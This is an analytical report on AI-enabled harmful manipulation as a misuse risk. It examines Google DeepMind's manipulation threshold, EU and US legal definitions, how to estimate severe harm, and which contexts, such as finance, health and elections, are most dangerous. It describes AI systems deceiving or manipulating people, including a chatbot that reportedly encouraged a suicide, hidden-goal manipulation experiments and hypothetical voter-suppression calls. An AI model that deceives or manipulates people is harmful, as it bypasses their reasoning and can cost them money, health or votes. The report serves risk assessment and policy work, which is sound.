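# Harmful manipulation by AI as a misuse risk: which contexts are most dangerous, and how to estimate severe harm

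## What harmful manipulation is, and the threshold written for it

Harmful manipulation is influence that changes what people believe or do by bypassing their reasoning, for example through deception, fear or false urgency. Salesmen, propagandists and confidence tricksters have long practised it, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can do it in conversation with many people at once. Since September 2025, Google, which develops Gemini, has listed harmful manipulation among the dangers it checks its most capable models for, in the same document that covers biological weapons and cyber attacks. The European Union addresses it in a law and a code of practice for AI developers.

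This report covers misuse, in which a person or group uses a model to manipulate others. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) lists synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting among the threats that EU guidance should specify. For example, a political operative could give a model forty thousand phone numbers in a closely fought district. The model would call each voter in a friendly local accent, answer questions, find out what the voter worries about, and keep talking about that until the voter decides to stay home.

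### Manipulation and its neighbours

Only some of what the model might say on such a call would be manipulation. The relevant distinctions come from philosophy and psychology, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to language models. The paper divides influence into coercion, exploitation (unjustly using someone's circumstances for one's own gain) and persuasion. It defines persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist, and splits it into rational and manipulative forms.

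Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. If the model accurately tells the voter how both candidates voted on a hospital closure, and she concludes that neither deserves her support, it has persuaded her rationally. She stays at home, as the operative wanted, but she could have checked the record and weighed it differently.

El-Sayed and colleagues call a model's output manipulative when it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences; it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. They also adopt the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between manipulation that bypasses reason, because the person never becomes aware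 of it, and manipulation that counters reason, by stirring up a fear or desire that the person notices but that overrides their judgement. A model that learns a voter lives alone can counter her reason in this way without lying, by repeatedly mentioning the unlit car park behind the polling station.

Deception is the special case of manipulation that plants a false belief. The model tells the voter that polling day has moved to Thursday.

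Coercion restricts a person's options but leaves her reasoning intact. "Vote, and your landlord will hear about it" is an open threat, and staying at home may be a sensible response. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe coercion as a forced restriction of the space in which someone decides. Nudging rearranges the choices without removing any. For example, an election office nudges people towards voting by post when it starts sending ballots to every household instead of only on request.

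The boundaries of manipulation are less clear than the examples suggest. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from nudging and coercion, but El-Sayed and colleagues had earlier listed default options and decoys as mechanisms of AI persuasion, and threats as a manipulative strategy. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert; Michael Klenk, whom El-Sayed and colleagues cite, argues that it does not. Most real conversations also mix manipulation with legitimate persuasion. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and then shame the client about his body. An evaluator will therefore probably do better to look for particular tactics in a transcript than to give the whole conversation one label.

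### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm is the damage that the influence itself does to a person's autonomy or thinking when it bypasses or overrides their reasoning. Outcome harm results from the changed belief or behaviour, such as lost savings, an untreated illness or a vote not cast.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. A voter who listens to the frightening call and still votes has, on this account, suffered process harm but no outcome harm. Manipulation always involves process harm, which is why many philosophers regard it as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act even when other considerations outweigh it. According to Akbulut and colleagues, outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change goes against the person's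 own interests. Someone might, for example, frighten a smoker into quitting, which would be in the smoker's interests. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who accepts good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

Their own paper concentrates on process harm. People largely agree that manipulation is wrong, but the value of an outcome varies by case. Advice to count calories, for example, helps one user and harms another who is already underweight. Processes are also easier to work on because they involve fewer confounding causes. And process harm should tend to produce outcome harm, since people make worse choices when someone exploits their biases.

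These are good reasons for somebody designing a chatbot's everyday behaviour, but they carry less weight for somebody deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which contains the manipulation threshold, has parallel thresholds for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all of them depend on additional expected harm "at severe scale". Deaths, injuries and financial losses can be measured on a common scale of that kind, but tens of thousands of small affronts to autonomy cannot, or not easily. If they could, ordinary advertising would presumably have passed the threshold long ago.

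In Google's own experiments, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics (process harm) did not consistently predict how well it changed people's beliefs and behaviour (outcome harm). Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for estimating harm.

Judging by outcomes is difficult, however, because nobody can observe the real outcomes before a model's release, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm on experimental subjects to measure it. They instead use small, low-stakes changes in belief and behaviour as an indicator. Most of the difficulty in applying the threshold lies in arguing from these small changes to severe harm.

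### Misuse, and a model that manipulates by itself

Google DeepMind's definition of misuse covers "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm". "Exfiltrated" means stolen, so the definition includes a thief who runs a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, where they likewise wrote of manipulative models that "could be misused".

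A model can also manipulate someone with no such person behind it. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged him to end his life. Their account includes no third party who directed the chatbot to do this. Cases like this matter a great deal, but studying them requires measuring the model's propensity, or how often it uses manipulative tactics. For misuse, it matters more what the model can do when somebody wants it to manipulate people. The operative in the election case already intends to manipulate, so a model that never does so unprompted might still serve him very well.

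In an awkward middle case, someone gives the model a hidden goal and leaves the method open. Akbulut and colleagues tested this. In one condition, they gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. They treat the goal-only condition as closer to the model's intrinsic tendency. That seems fair as a description of how the model picks its tactics, but a person still chose the goal and hid it from the target, so real-world harm from such a set-up would often be misuse as well.

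### The threshold, phrase by phrase

Google calls this kind of threshold a Critical Capability Level, a level of capability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model meets the manipulation threshold if it "possesses manipulative capabilities sufficient" to produce certain effects. Because the definition sets safeguards aside, a model that refuses every manipulative request can still meet it. Google considers refusals later, when it assesses residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

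The threshold describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". Google DeepMind defines neither adverb. On a plain reading, "systematically" means that the effect recurs across people and conversations, so a misuser could rely on it. "Substantially" refers to the size of the change, but it is unclear whether that means a large shift in each person or a modest shift in many, and the same model could meet one standard and fail the other. The phrase also calls for a change in both beliefs and behaviour. A voter who tells a survey that she feels less inclined to vote, and then votes, has changed only on the belief side.

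These changes have to occur in "identified high stakes contexts". A high-stakes context is a kind of decision, such as investing or vaccinating, in which a changed choice can cause people to lose money, health, life or political rights. "Identified" implies that somebody has already picked the contexts, but the framework doesn't list them. Google DeepMind states only that it has developed specific scenarios for each of its risk domains. Akbulut and colleagues ran their studies on public policy, finance and health, which gives some idea of the contexts the company is considering.

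The changes must also come about "over the course of interactions with the model", which affects which channels of influence count. A model can talk with its target, or it can write posts, scripts and leaflets that people then spread. El-Sayed and colleagues study both, provided that someone could use the text word for word, but they exclude general advice on how to be persuasive. Google's phrase fits conversation much better than it fits material that people spread. The voter on the telephone interacts with the model, but a neighbour who reads a leaflet it wrote does not. The operative who ordered the leaflet does interact with the model, but his beliefs don't change.

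El-Sayed and colleagues give reasons for singling out conversation: a model can adjust its approach to each reply, long exchanges allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, and humans review only a tiny fraction of what passes between models and users. Still, a strict reading of the threshold would exclude mass-produced propaganda, while Google DeepMind's general description of the domain is wider, covering misuse "in ways that could reasonably result in large scale harm". Anyone who applies the threshold should state which reading they use, because estimates, particularly for politics, could differ considerably between the two.

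The changes must also be "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Reasonably" means that there must be a credible path from changed minds to damage, but not proof. A footnote to the weapons threshold, which also applies to the other misuse thresholds, defines "additional" as relative to "a baseline without generative AI". The operative's calls therefore have to be compared with what he could have done using hired callers, recorded messages and printed leaflets. The baseline excludes last year's chatbots and competitors' models, so if five companies release equally manipulative models, each of the five can meet the threshold. Google DeepMind considers the other companies' models only later, when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. At that stage, it treats the wide availability of similarly capable models with weak safeguards as a reason to think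 that one more release adds little risk.

Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its size. If a model creates a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss and otherwise does nothing, the expected harm is

$$0.01 \times \$10\ \text{billion} = \$100\ \text{million}.$$

If the chance was already 0.4% without generative AI, the same model adds only 0.6 percentage points, or $60 million in expected harm. The phrase "expected harm at severe scale" is ambiguous here. It could mean that the expected harm, $60 million, has to be severe, or that the possible outcome, $10 billion, has to be severe and the model has to make it appreciably more likely. The framework does not specify which reading applies, and for a rare disaster the choice may determine whether the model meets the threshold.

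Google DeepMind does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars. The closest it comes to a definition is in the 2026 version of its framework, which adds Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe". The framework has these levels for weapons and for risks from misaligned models and automated AI research, but not for manipulation. A model that enabled significant but not severe manipulation would therefore fall under no level in the framework, though Google's other safety policies could still apply to it.

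### An exploratory threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, introduced the manipulation threshold on 22 September 2025, and the wording has not changed since. Google's two earlier versions, published in May 2024 and February 2025, did not include it. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late July. For manipulation, the practical change in version 3.1 was to raise the recommended protection against model theft from security level 2 to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The company recommends no higher level because it expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly than other threats and thinks society can mount its own defences.

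Both versions label the threshold "exploratory". In an accompanying note, Google DeepMind calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and warns that the threshold may change substantially. Before general release, a model that reaches the threshold still needs a safety case, which is a reviewable argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company explicitly exempted version 3.0's exploratory thresholds for misaligned models from its criteria for acceptable risk, but it made no such exemption for manipulation.

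### The European definitions

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess their most advanced models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition of the final text of July 2025, defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting either a large population or a few people who make high-stakes decisions. This can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, "particularly through multi-turn interactions" and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

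This definition is broader than Google's threshold in several respects. It includes persuasion without requiring that it be irrational, although "distortion" suggests that the drafters did not have honest argument in mind. The word "particularly" leaves room for leaflets and posts, and the realistic scenarios discussed by the European Commission's taskforce of signatories included widely distributed AI-generated content as well as chatbots, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The definition also makes explicit, where Google's wording leaves it open, that harm can become large because a model reaches very many people or because it reaches a single important decision-maker, such as a finance minister. But it has no counterpart to "severe scale", and signatories have to set their own criteria for which risks they accept.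 The European Partnership for Democracy complains that the language remains too abstract to act on, at least for elections.

The AI Act itself goes further and bans some manipulation outright. *Article 5* covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only if all these conditions are met. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban can apply where nobody intended to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". This reading fits the phrase "or the effect".

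Article 5 requires both a harmful outcome and a manipulative technique, while the Code defines manipulation by distorted beliefs or behaviour, with damage to democracy and fundamental rights as a possible consequence. Akbulut and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe both European texts as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The larger contrast with Google is that Google can release a model above its threshold if the safeguards are good enough. Under Article 5 no assessment or consent makes a banned practice lawful, and fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a page of an independent guide to the Act. The harm also does not have to be vast. An AI system that manipulated one pensioner into giving up her savings could fall under the ban while falling far below a threshold set at severe scale.

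## Deciding how much harm counts as severe

Google DeepMind has not published its severity bar, the amount above which harm counts as severe. Using a model to defraud one pensioner does not cause severe harm in Google's sense, and using it to defraud every pensioner in France presumably does, but the bar could be anywhere between the two. The glossary added to the company's framework in April 2026 uses "severe" and "significant" to separate Critical Capability Levels from the lower Tracked Capability Levels. It defines neither word, so a reader can tell that severe harm is worse than significant harm but not whether it starts at ten deaths or ten thousand.

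The same gap affects chemical and biological weapons, where the framework has both tiers. Both concern attackers with low to medium resources, and they differ mainly in whether the risk is called "significant" or "severe". A researcher at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, criticises this in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post that gives a personal view, not GovAI's. The researcher welcomes the lower tier but wants future versions of the framework to explain how a significant weapons risk differs from a severe one.

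The gap probably matters more for manipulation, which has no lower tier for risks that fall just short of severe. Weapons also tend to do their damage in attacks, and an expert can at least try to count the casualties. The harm manipulation does to a person can range from money wasted on a useless vitamin to death.

Google may well have an internal figure, but an outsider who wants to check the company's decisions still has to choose one. The obvious sources are the definitions that other companies and legislators have published.

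### The published definitions

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, sets the highest threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tests its models for their most serious dangers, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 draft, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar figure but referred only to harm to "many individuals".

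The definition may change again. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework to its newest model on 1 September.

American state laws set a much lower bar. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

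Older commentary on New York's RAISE Act discusses "critical harm", the term used in the version that legislators passed in 2025 and have since repealed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a compromise that replaced much of the original with text similar to California's AI safety law, SB 53. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date.

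California's SB 53 uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. OpenAI repeats them in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, although its summary includes deaths but not serious injuries. OpenAI therefore has two thresholds, and it acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

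The EU's AI Act has no comparable number. Article 3 defines a "serious incident", which companies must report, and a single death is enough to qualify. The Code of Practice leaves signatories to set their own thresholds. According to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each danger, including at least one that their model has not reached.

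| Definition | Amount of harm | One event or a total? | Does it cover manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified, but OpenAI tracks only risks whose harm is immediate or beyond remedy | No; OpenAI deals with persuasion under other policies |
| Catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident | Only theft by false pretence, by a model that nobody meaningfully supervises |
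| Catastrophic risk (formerly critical harm), New York State Legislature's RAISE Act | Same as California | A single incident | Same as California |
| Serious incident, EU AI Act | One death or serious harm to someone's health; serious harm to property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | A single incident | Yes, because the definition has no list of causes |

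These definitions fit manipulation poorly, as the last column shows. New York's act applies to three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. Theft by false pretence is one of the listed crimes, so an investment fraud that a model ran by itself could qualify, but the same fraud probably would not if a gang supervised it week by week, even if it took $2 billion. The list does not include persuading parents to refuse a vaccine, even if many children die as a result.

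New York's act also excludes falls in the value of shares. If a false rumour cut a bank's market value by $50 billion, none of that loss would count under the act, though customers' lost deposits might count if the bank failed.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm, in contrast, does not depend on the cause, so a thousand deaths from manipulated medical decisions would count towards it. OpenAI instead excludes persuasion through the five criteria a danger must meet to be tracked. It states that persuasion does not fit these criteria but does not specify which ones it fails. Persuasion most likely fails the requirement that the harm be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. Victims of a slow fraud campaign may lose money for months, which gives banks time to block payments and newspapers time to warn readers.

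Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's covered manipulation or persuasion as a threat. OpenAI's newer governance framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four dangers, but OpenAI estimates severity and probability only for the other three. It prefers to handle manipulation by monitoring models after release. Anyone who applies an existing numerical threshold for severe harm to manipulation is therefore using a definition that legislators or companies wrote mainly for weapons, cyber attacks and models that escape human control.

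### Two readings of "expected harm at severe scale"

Even with a number for the severity bar, an evaluator has to decide what to compare with it, because Google's phrase can refer to the expected harm or to the possible event. Here $B$ is the severity bar, $L$ is the harm in a given year, and the subscripts 1 and 0 denote the worlds with and without the model.

On the first reading, the expected harm itself has to pass the bar:

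$$E_1[L] - E_0[L] \geq B.$$

On the second, harm above the bar has to become more likely by at least some amount $\delta$:

$$P_1(L \geq B) - P_0(L \geq B) \geq \delta.$$

Suppose a model adds a 0.1% chance of a banking panic that would cost $200 billion. The additional expected harm is

$$0.001 \times \$200\ \text{billion} = \$200\ \text{million},$$

which fails a $1 billion bar on the first reading. To pass, the model would have to add a 0.5% chance of the panic. On the second reading, the loss is two hundred times the bar, and the only question is whether an extra chance of one in a thousand is large enough to matter.

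The wording of the threshold favours the first reading, since "at severe scale" describes the expected harm. Other parts of the framework fit the second reading better. Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels by a "heightened risk of severe harm" and considers safeguards adequate once they reduce the "increase in likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level. OpenAI's capability thresholds mark meaningful increases in the risk of severe harm, and New York's act concerns a "material risk" of a large incident. In all of these, severity describes the event, and its probability is judged separately.

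The second reading is therefore closer to common practice, but it needs a value for $\delta$, and neither OpenAI nor New York gives a number for "meaningful" or "material". Without a minimum, almost any capable model would meet the threshold, because it surely raises the chance of some disaster by one in a billion. The first reading avoids this problem but treats a certain loss of $1 billion as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion. Many people would consider the chance of losing $1 trillion worse, since a society can absorb a $1 billion loss but might not recover from one a thousand times larger.

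The first reading also works badly with a high threshold. If severe harm starts at $200 billion, a model that adds a 1% chance of disaster reaches that threshold only if the disaster would cost at least $20 trillion, most of a year's output of the United States economy. Hardly any rare event could cause that much damage, and frontier safety frameworks exist in large part to prevent rare events.

Which kinds of misuse count as severe also depends on the reading. If fraudsters with a manipulative model are nearly certain to take an extra $5,000 each from 300,000 people in a year, the expected harm is about $1.5 billion, which passes the lower bar on the first reading. On the second, it passes only if the evaluator treats the year's many separate frauds as one severe outcome. The banking panic has the opposite pattern. An evaluator who applies only one reading could overlook the fraud or the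 panic, so it makes sense to apply both.

### Adding up small losses

Whether those 300,000 frauds count as severe harm depends on whether small losses should be added together. Diffuse harm is many small or medium losses spread over many people. Manipulation by chatbot seems especially likely to cause it because one model can hold many conversations at once.

The main argument for adding up harm across incidents is that each victim is just as badly off whether or not the others were harmed in the same incident. A single-incident rule also gives odd results when many criminals use the same model. If 400 gangs each use it to steal $2.5 million, the total is $1 billion, but the thefts would be hard to count as one incident. If one gang stole the same sum in one campaign, the theft might fall within New York's definition, which does not specify how far a single incident extends.

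Google's wording also suggests adding up small harms. A model that changes beliefs "systematically" does so repeatedly, and Google DeepMind describes the whole domain as misuse that could lead to "large scale harm", so both phrases fit many small frauds.

On the other hand, nearly every popular technology does a great deal of harm if one adds up enough small losses. A chatbot that talked 500 million users into one pointless $2 purchase a year would cost them $1 billion, but a moderately successful advertising campaign for bottled water would cost consumers as much. A severity threshold low enough to include both would not distinguish dangerous models from ordinary commerce.

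Adding up losses across many people also magnifies measurement errors. If an experiment overestimates the average loss by $2 per person, the total for 500 million users will be $1 billion too high. An evaluator can sometimes measure a large loss to each of a few thousand victims reasonably well, but a tiny loss to each of 500 million people will usually be too small to distinguish from noise.

A third objection is that concentrated harm can cause further damage that the same losses would not cause if spread out. A bank that collapses over a weekend can bankrupt its creditors and the firms that pay wages through it. The same amount lost to small frauds over a year leaves the banking system intact, and police, insurers and banks already have procedures for such cases.

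The objections about trivial losses and noisy measurements apply much less when each loss is serious for the person who suffers it. A reasonable compromise is to add up only the harms that would each matter on their own, such as the loss of someone's savings or a missed cancer treatment, and to leave out the $2 purchases. The EU's ban on manipulative systems is a partial precedent, since it applies only where someone suffers significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Deciding which harms to count still takes judgement, because a $500 loss may be an annoyance to one person and a month's food to another. The point about bank collapses is a reason to report the largest single event separately from the total, so that readers can see whether the harm is diffuse or concentrated.

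Adding up harm also requires a time limit, because any steady harm eventually passes every threshold. A model that causes $200 million in losses a year reaches a $1 billion threshold after five years. One year is a sensible limit because it allows comparison between models and with annual figures for fraud or deaths, and because developers now tend to replace their leading models within about a year. The main drawback is that thieves can keep using stolen copies of a model for much longer, so an evaluator who expects theft should also give the total for later years.

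Some harm also appears long after the conversation that caused it. If a model persuades a mother to refuse a measles vaccine for her baby, the child may fall ill four years later. It seems best to count that illness in the year of the conversation, when the misuse took place.

### Deaths, money and elections

Health misuse can kill people and also take their money, so evaluators sometimes need one scale for both. Governments already have one. When officials decide whether a safer road junction is worth building, they use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay for preventing one expected death:

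$$100{,}000 \times \$132 = \$13.2\ \text{million}.$$

The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million as the value of a statistical life for 2023. This figure does not measure what any particular person is worth, and few people would accept that amount in exchange for certain death.

Suppose a network of fake cancer clinics uses a model to talk patients out of chemotherapy. Thirty patients die who would otherwise have lived, and the clinics' customers lose $700 million. Neither figure alone reaches the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. But if each death is valued at $13.2 million, the deaths add $396 million, which brings the total to about $1.1 billion and over the threshold.

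The conversion also shows that the published definitions value lives more highly than governments do. Fifty deaths come to $660 million at the official value, but California and New York set their thresholds at fifty deaths or $1 billion, which implies $20 million per person. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its definition implies $100 million per person. The real gap is even wider, because these definitions count serious injuries together with deaths, and officials value an injury at less than a life. A harm can therefore meet the threshold for deaths while its converted value is still far below the threshold for money. An evaluator should count a harm as severe if it meets either threshold, and use the conversion only for mixed cases such as the clinics.

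The official value of a life also varies between countries, largely because richer people can pay more for safety. An evaluator who used each country's own figure would treat a death in Malawi as far less severe than one in Switzerland. That may be defensible when a government is spending its own taxpayers' money on roads, but it is hard to defend in a measure of severe harm, so it is better to use one value for everyone.

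A changed election result does not fit on this scale. Willingness to pay works for deaths because almost everyone wants to avoid dying, but voters disagree about who should win. If manipulators reversed a close national election, the true winner's supporters might pay a great deal to undo the result, but the other side's supporters might pay nearly as much to keep it. The difference could be close to zero, which would imply that stealing an election does almost no harm.

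Counting the effects of the new government's policies creates a different problem, because the estimate would then reflect the evaluator's politics. An evaluator who expects the government's health reforms to save 5,000 lives would have to conclude that the manipulation did good, while a colleague who disliked the reforms would conclude that it did harm. Some effects of a disputed election have a monetary cost, such as a repeat vote or damage from riots, but those costs leave out the central wrong, which is that the voters did not get to choose their government.

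The EU's definition of a serious incident avoids this difficulty by including breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights without assigning them a monetary value. Evaluators can similarly report political harm as the number of votes changed and the added chance of a different winner, and state that they treat a reversed national election as a severe event. They can then apply the second reading using only the change in probability, but they can't apply the first because there are no monetary amounts to add up.

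### A low bar and a high bar

The estimates for finance, health and politics below use two bars. The low bar is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in losses. These numbers come from California and New York laws, but the low bar is easier to meet because it drops the laws' lists of causes and their single-incident rule. Manipulation under human direction therefore counts, and serious losses add up over a year.

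The high bar is 2,000 people dead or gravely injured, or $200 billion in losses, within the same one-year period. These are the smallest round figures that fit OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions".

On the first reading, the additional expected harm over the year must exceed the bar. On the second, the evaluator asks whether a possible outcome exceeds the bar and states how much more likely the model makes it. Readers can then decide whether that increase is large enough. A reversed national election can't be measured against either bar, so it needs its own entry.

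The higher bar is 40 times the lower one in people and 200 times in money, so many estimates will fall between them. Whether the harm in those cases is severe depends on which bar is used, and measuring the model more precisely will not settle it.

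## Choosing which contexts to assess

The choice of high-stakes contexts partly determines whether a model is found to meet Google's manipulation threshold. A model that could persuade thousands of people to give up their pensions might look harmless if evaluators tested it only on choices between vitamins.

### How Google chose its domains

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says in one sentence that the company focused on high-risk domains its internal experts judged "least remote". It does not say who the experts were, which domains they rejected or how they judged remoteness. It also does not list the chosen domains, though Akbulut and colleagues later published studies on public policy, finance and health.

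Google DeepMind worked more systematically on other dangers. For weapons, it drew on public literature, case studies and expert surveys as well as its own experts. For cyber attacks, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, divided each into stages, and asked specialists what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could automate. It describes no comparable study of past manipulation, although there have been many frauds, health scares and propaganda campaigns to examine.

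Expected harm depends on the size of the harm as well as its remoteness. Suppose a pension fraud has a 10% chance of costing $1 billion in a year, and a banking panic has a 0.5% chance of costing $100 billion. The panic is more remote, but its expected harm is $500 million, compared with $100 million for the fraud.

In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues gave a longer list of particularly sensitive contexts: politics, law, finance, and AI assistants and companions, with medicine added in an appendix. Some of their evidence concerned mistakes by chatbots rather than people using chatbots to manipulate others. A lawyer relied on court cases that a chatbot had invented, and chatbots gave inaccurate medical and financial advice. These incidents suggest that people act on what chatbots tell them about law, health and money.

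The names of Google's domains also cover many more kinds of decision than the experiments tested. Akbulut and colleagues asked finance participants to divide a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. Health participants chose between two invented food supplements. Severe harm would come from other decisions, such as sending savings to a fraudster or refusing chemotherapy. It makes more sense for an assessor to list decisions than subjects, because an experiment on choosing a sleeping aid doesn't test all of health.

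King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, argues that the results validate the company's targeted approach, because success in one domain did not predict success in another. That is a good reason to test each context separately, but it doesn't justify choosing these three. It also makes the untested contexts more worrying, since nobody can infer their results from the tested ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

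Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must develop scenarios of how each risk they identify could arise in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A useful manipulation scenario would specify the misuser, the people targeted, the decision the misuser wants from them and the resulting harm. To decide which scenarios justify an expensive test, assessors need criteria that outsiders can check.

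### Seven criteria

The loss from each changed decision determines how many people a misuser has to persuade. A useless supplement might cost $50, so a misuser would need 20 million extra purchases to cause losses of $1 billion, the low severity bar. If the misuser instead persuades people to move pensions of $50,000 into a fake fund, 20,000 victims would be enough to cause the same loss.

Some decisions are also easier to reverse than others. An investor who has put too much money into a risky fund can usually sell the next morning and lose little. A patient who postpones cancer surgery for a year can change her mind too, but by then the tumour may be inoperable.

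Reach depends on how many people face the decision and on whether a misuser can find them. More than 150 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, and campaigns can obtain lists of registered voters. About two million Americans a year learn that they have cancer, and their medical records are confidential, so a seller of fake cures has a smaller audience that is harder to find.

The misuser also needs a reason to make the effort. Investment fraud makes money, which a successful fraudster can spend on more computing power. Most people would earn nothing by persuading strangers to refuse a measles vaccine, so those with a reason to try are mainly ideologues, hostile states and sellers of alternative remedies.

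Manipulation is probably easier where people already take advice from AI. A companion app's user starts the conversation herself and returns every evening, while a voter has to accept a call from a stranger. But a user's trust in an AI helps a misuser only if he controls what it says, so a criminal who can't change Gemini's answers gains little from a patient's trust in Gemini. Akbulut and colleagues suggest testing a model in the high-risk domains where people are expected to use it. That advice suits accidental harm better than misuse, because a criminal may use the model in a domain its developer didn't expect.

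Existing defences vary widely between contexts. A bank can hold a suspicious payment and call the customer, but when a patient stops taking her heart tablets, often nobody notices until she falls ill. Google DeepMind's argument that society can defend itself is therefore stronger for bank transfers than for heart tablets.

The speed of harm matters because defences take time to work. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, two days after it announced a loss on its investments. A fall in vaccination rates may take years to produce a large outbreak, which gives health officials time to respond. Google DeepMind expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly, which seems right for vaccination but wrong for a bank run.

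### Applying the criteria

The table covers Google's three domains and the three that Akbulut and colleagues name as possible subjects for future work: mental health, companionship and romance. The entries are rough judgements about rich countries, not measurements.

| Context | Loss per changed decision | Reversible? | People within reach | Misuser's gain | Reliance on AI | Existing defences | Speed of harm |
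|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Up to a person's life savings | Sometimes, if a bank acts quickly | Most adults | High | Moderate | Strong at banks, weaker for cryptocurrency | Hours to months |
| Health | Up to a life | Often not | Many, but few face a grave choice at any one time | Low, except for sellers of false cures and political actors | Moderate | Doctors and regulators, who may not learn of a refusal | Weeks to years |
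| Politics | Usually tiny, but large in a close election | Not before the next election | The whole electorate | High for campaigns and foreign states | Uncertain | Rival campaigns, journalists, election officials | Weeks to months |
| Mental health | Up to a life | Often not | Fewer people, some of them highly susceptible | Usually low | High for some users | Families and crisis services, if they find out | Hours to months |
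| Companionship | Small until the companion asks for something | Usually, at first | Users of companion apps | Mostly indirect, through trust | High | Few, because the conversations are private | Months |
| Romance | Up to a person's life savings | Seldom | Adults looking for a partner | High | Varies; victims may think they are talking to a person | Dating sites and banks, often late | Weeks to months |

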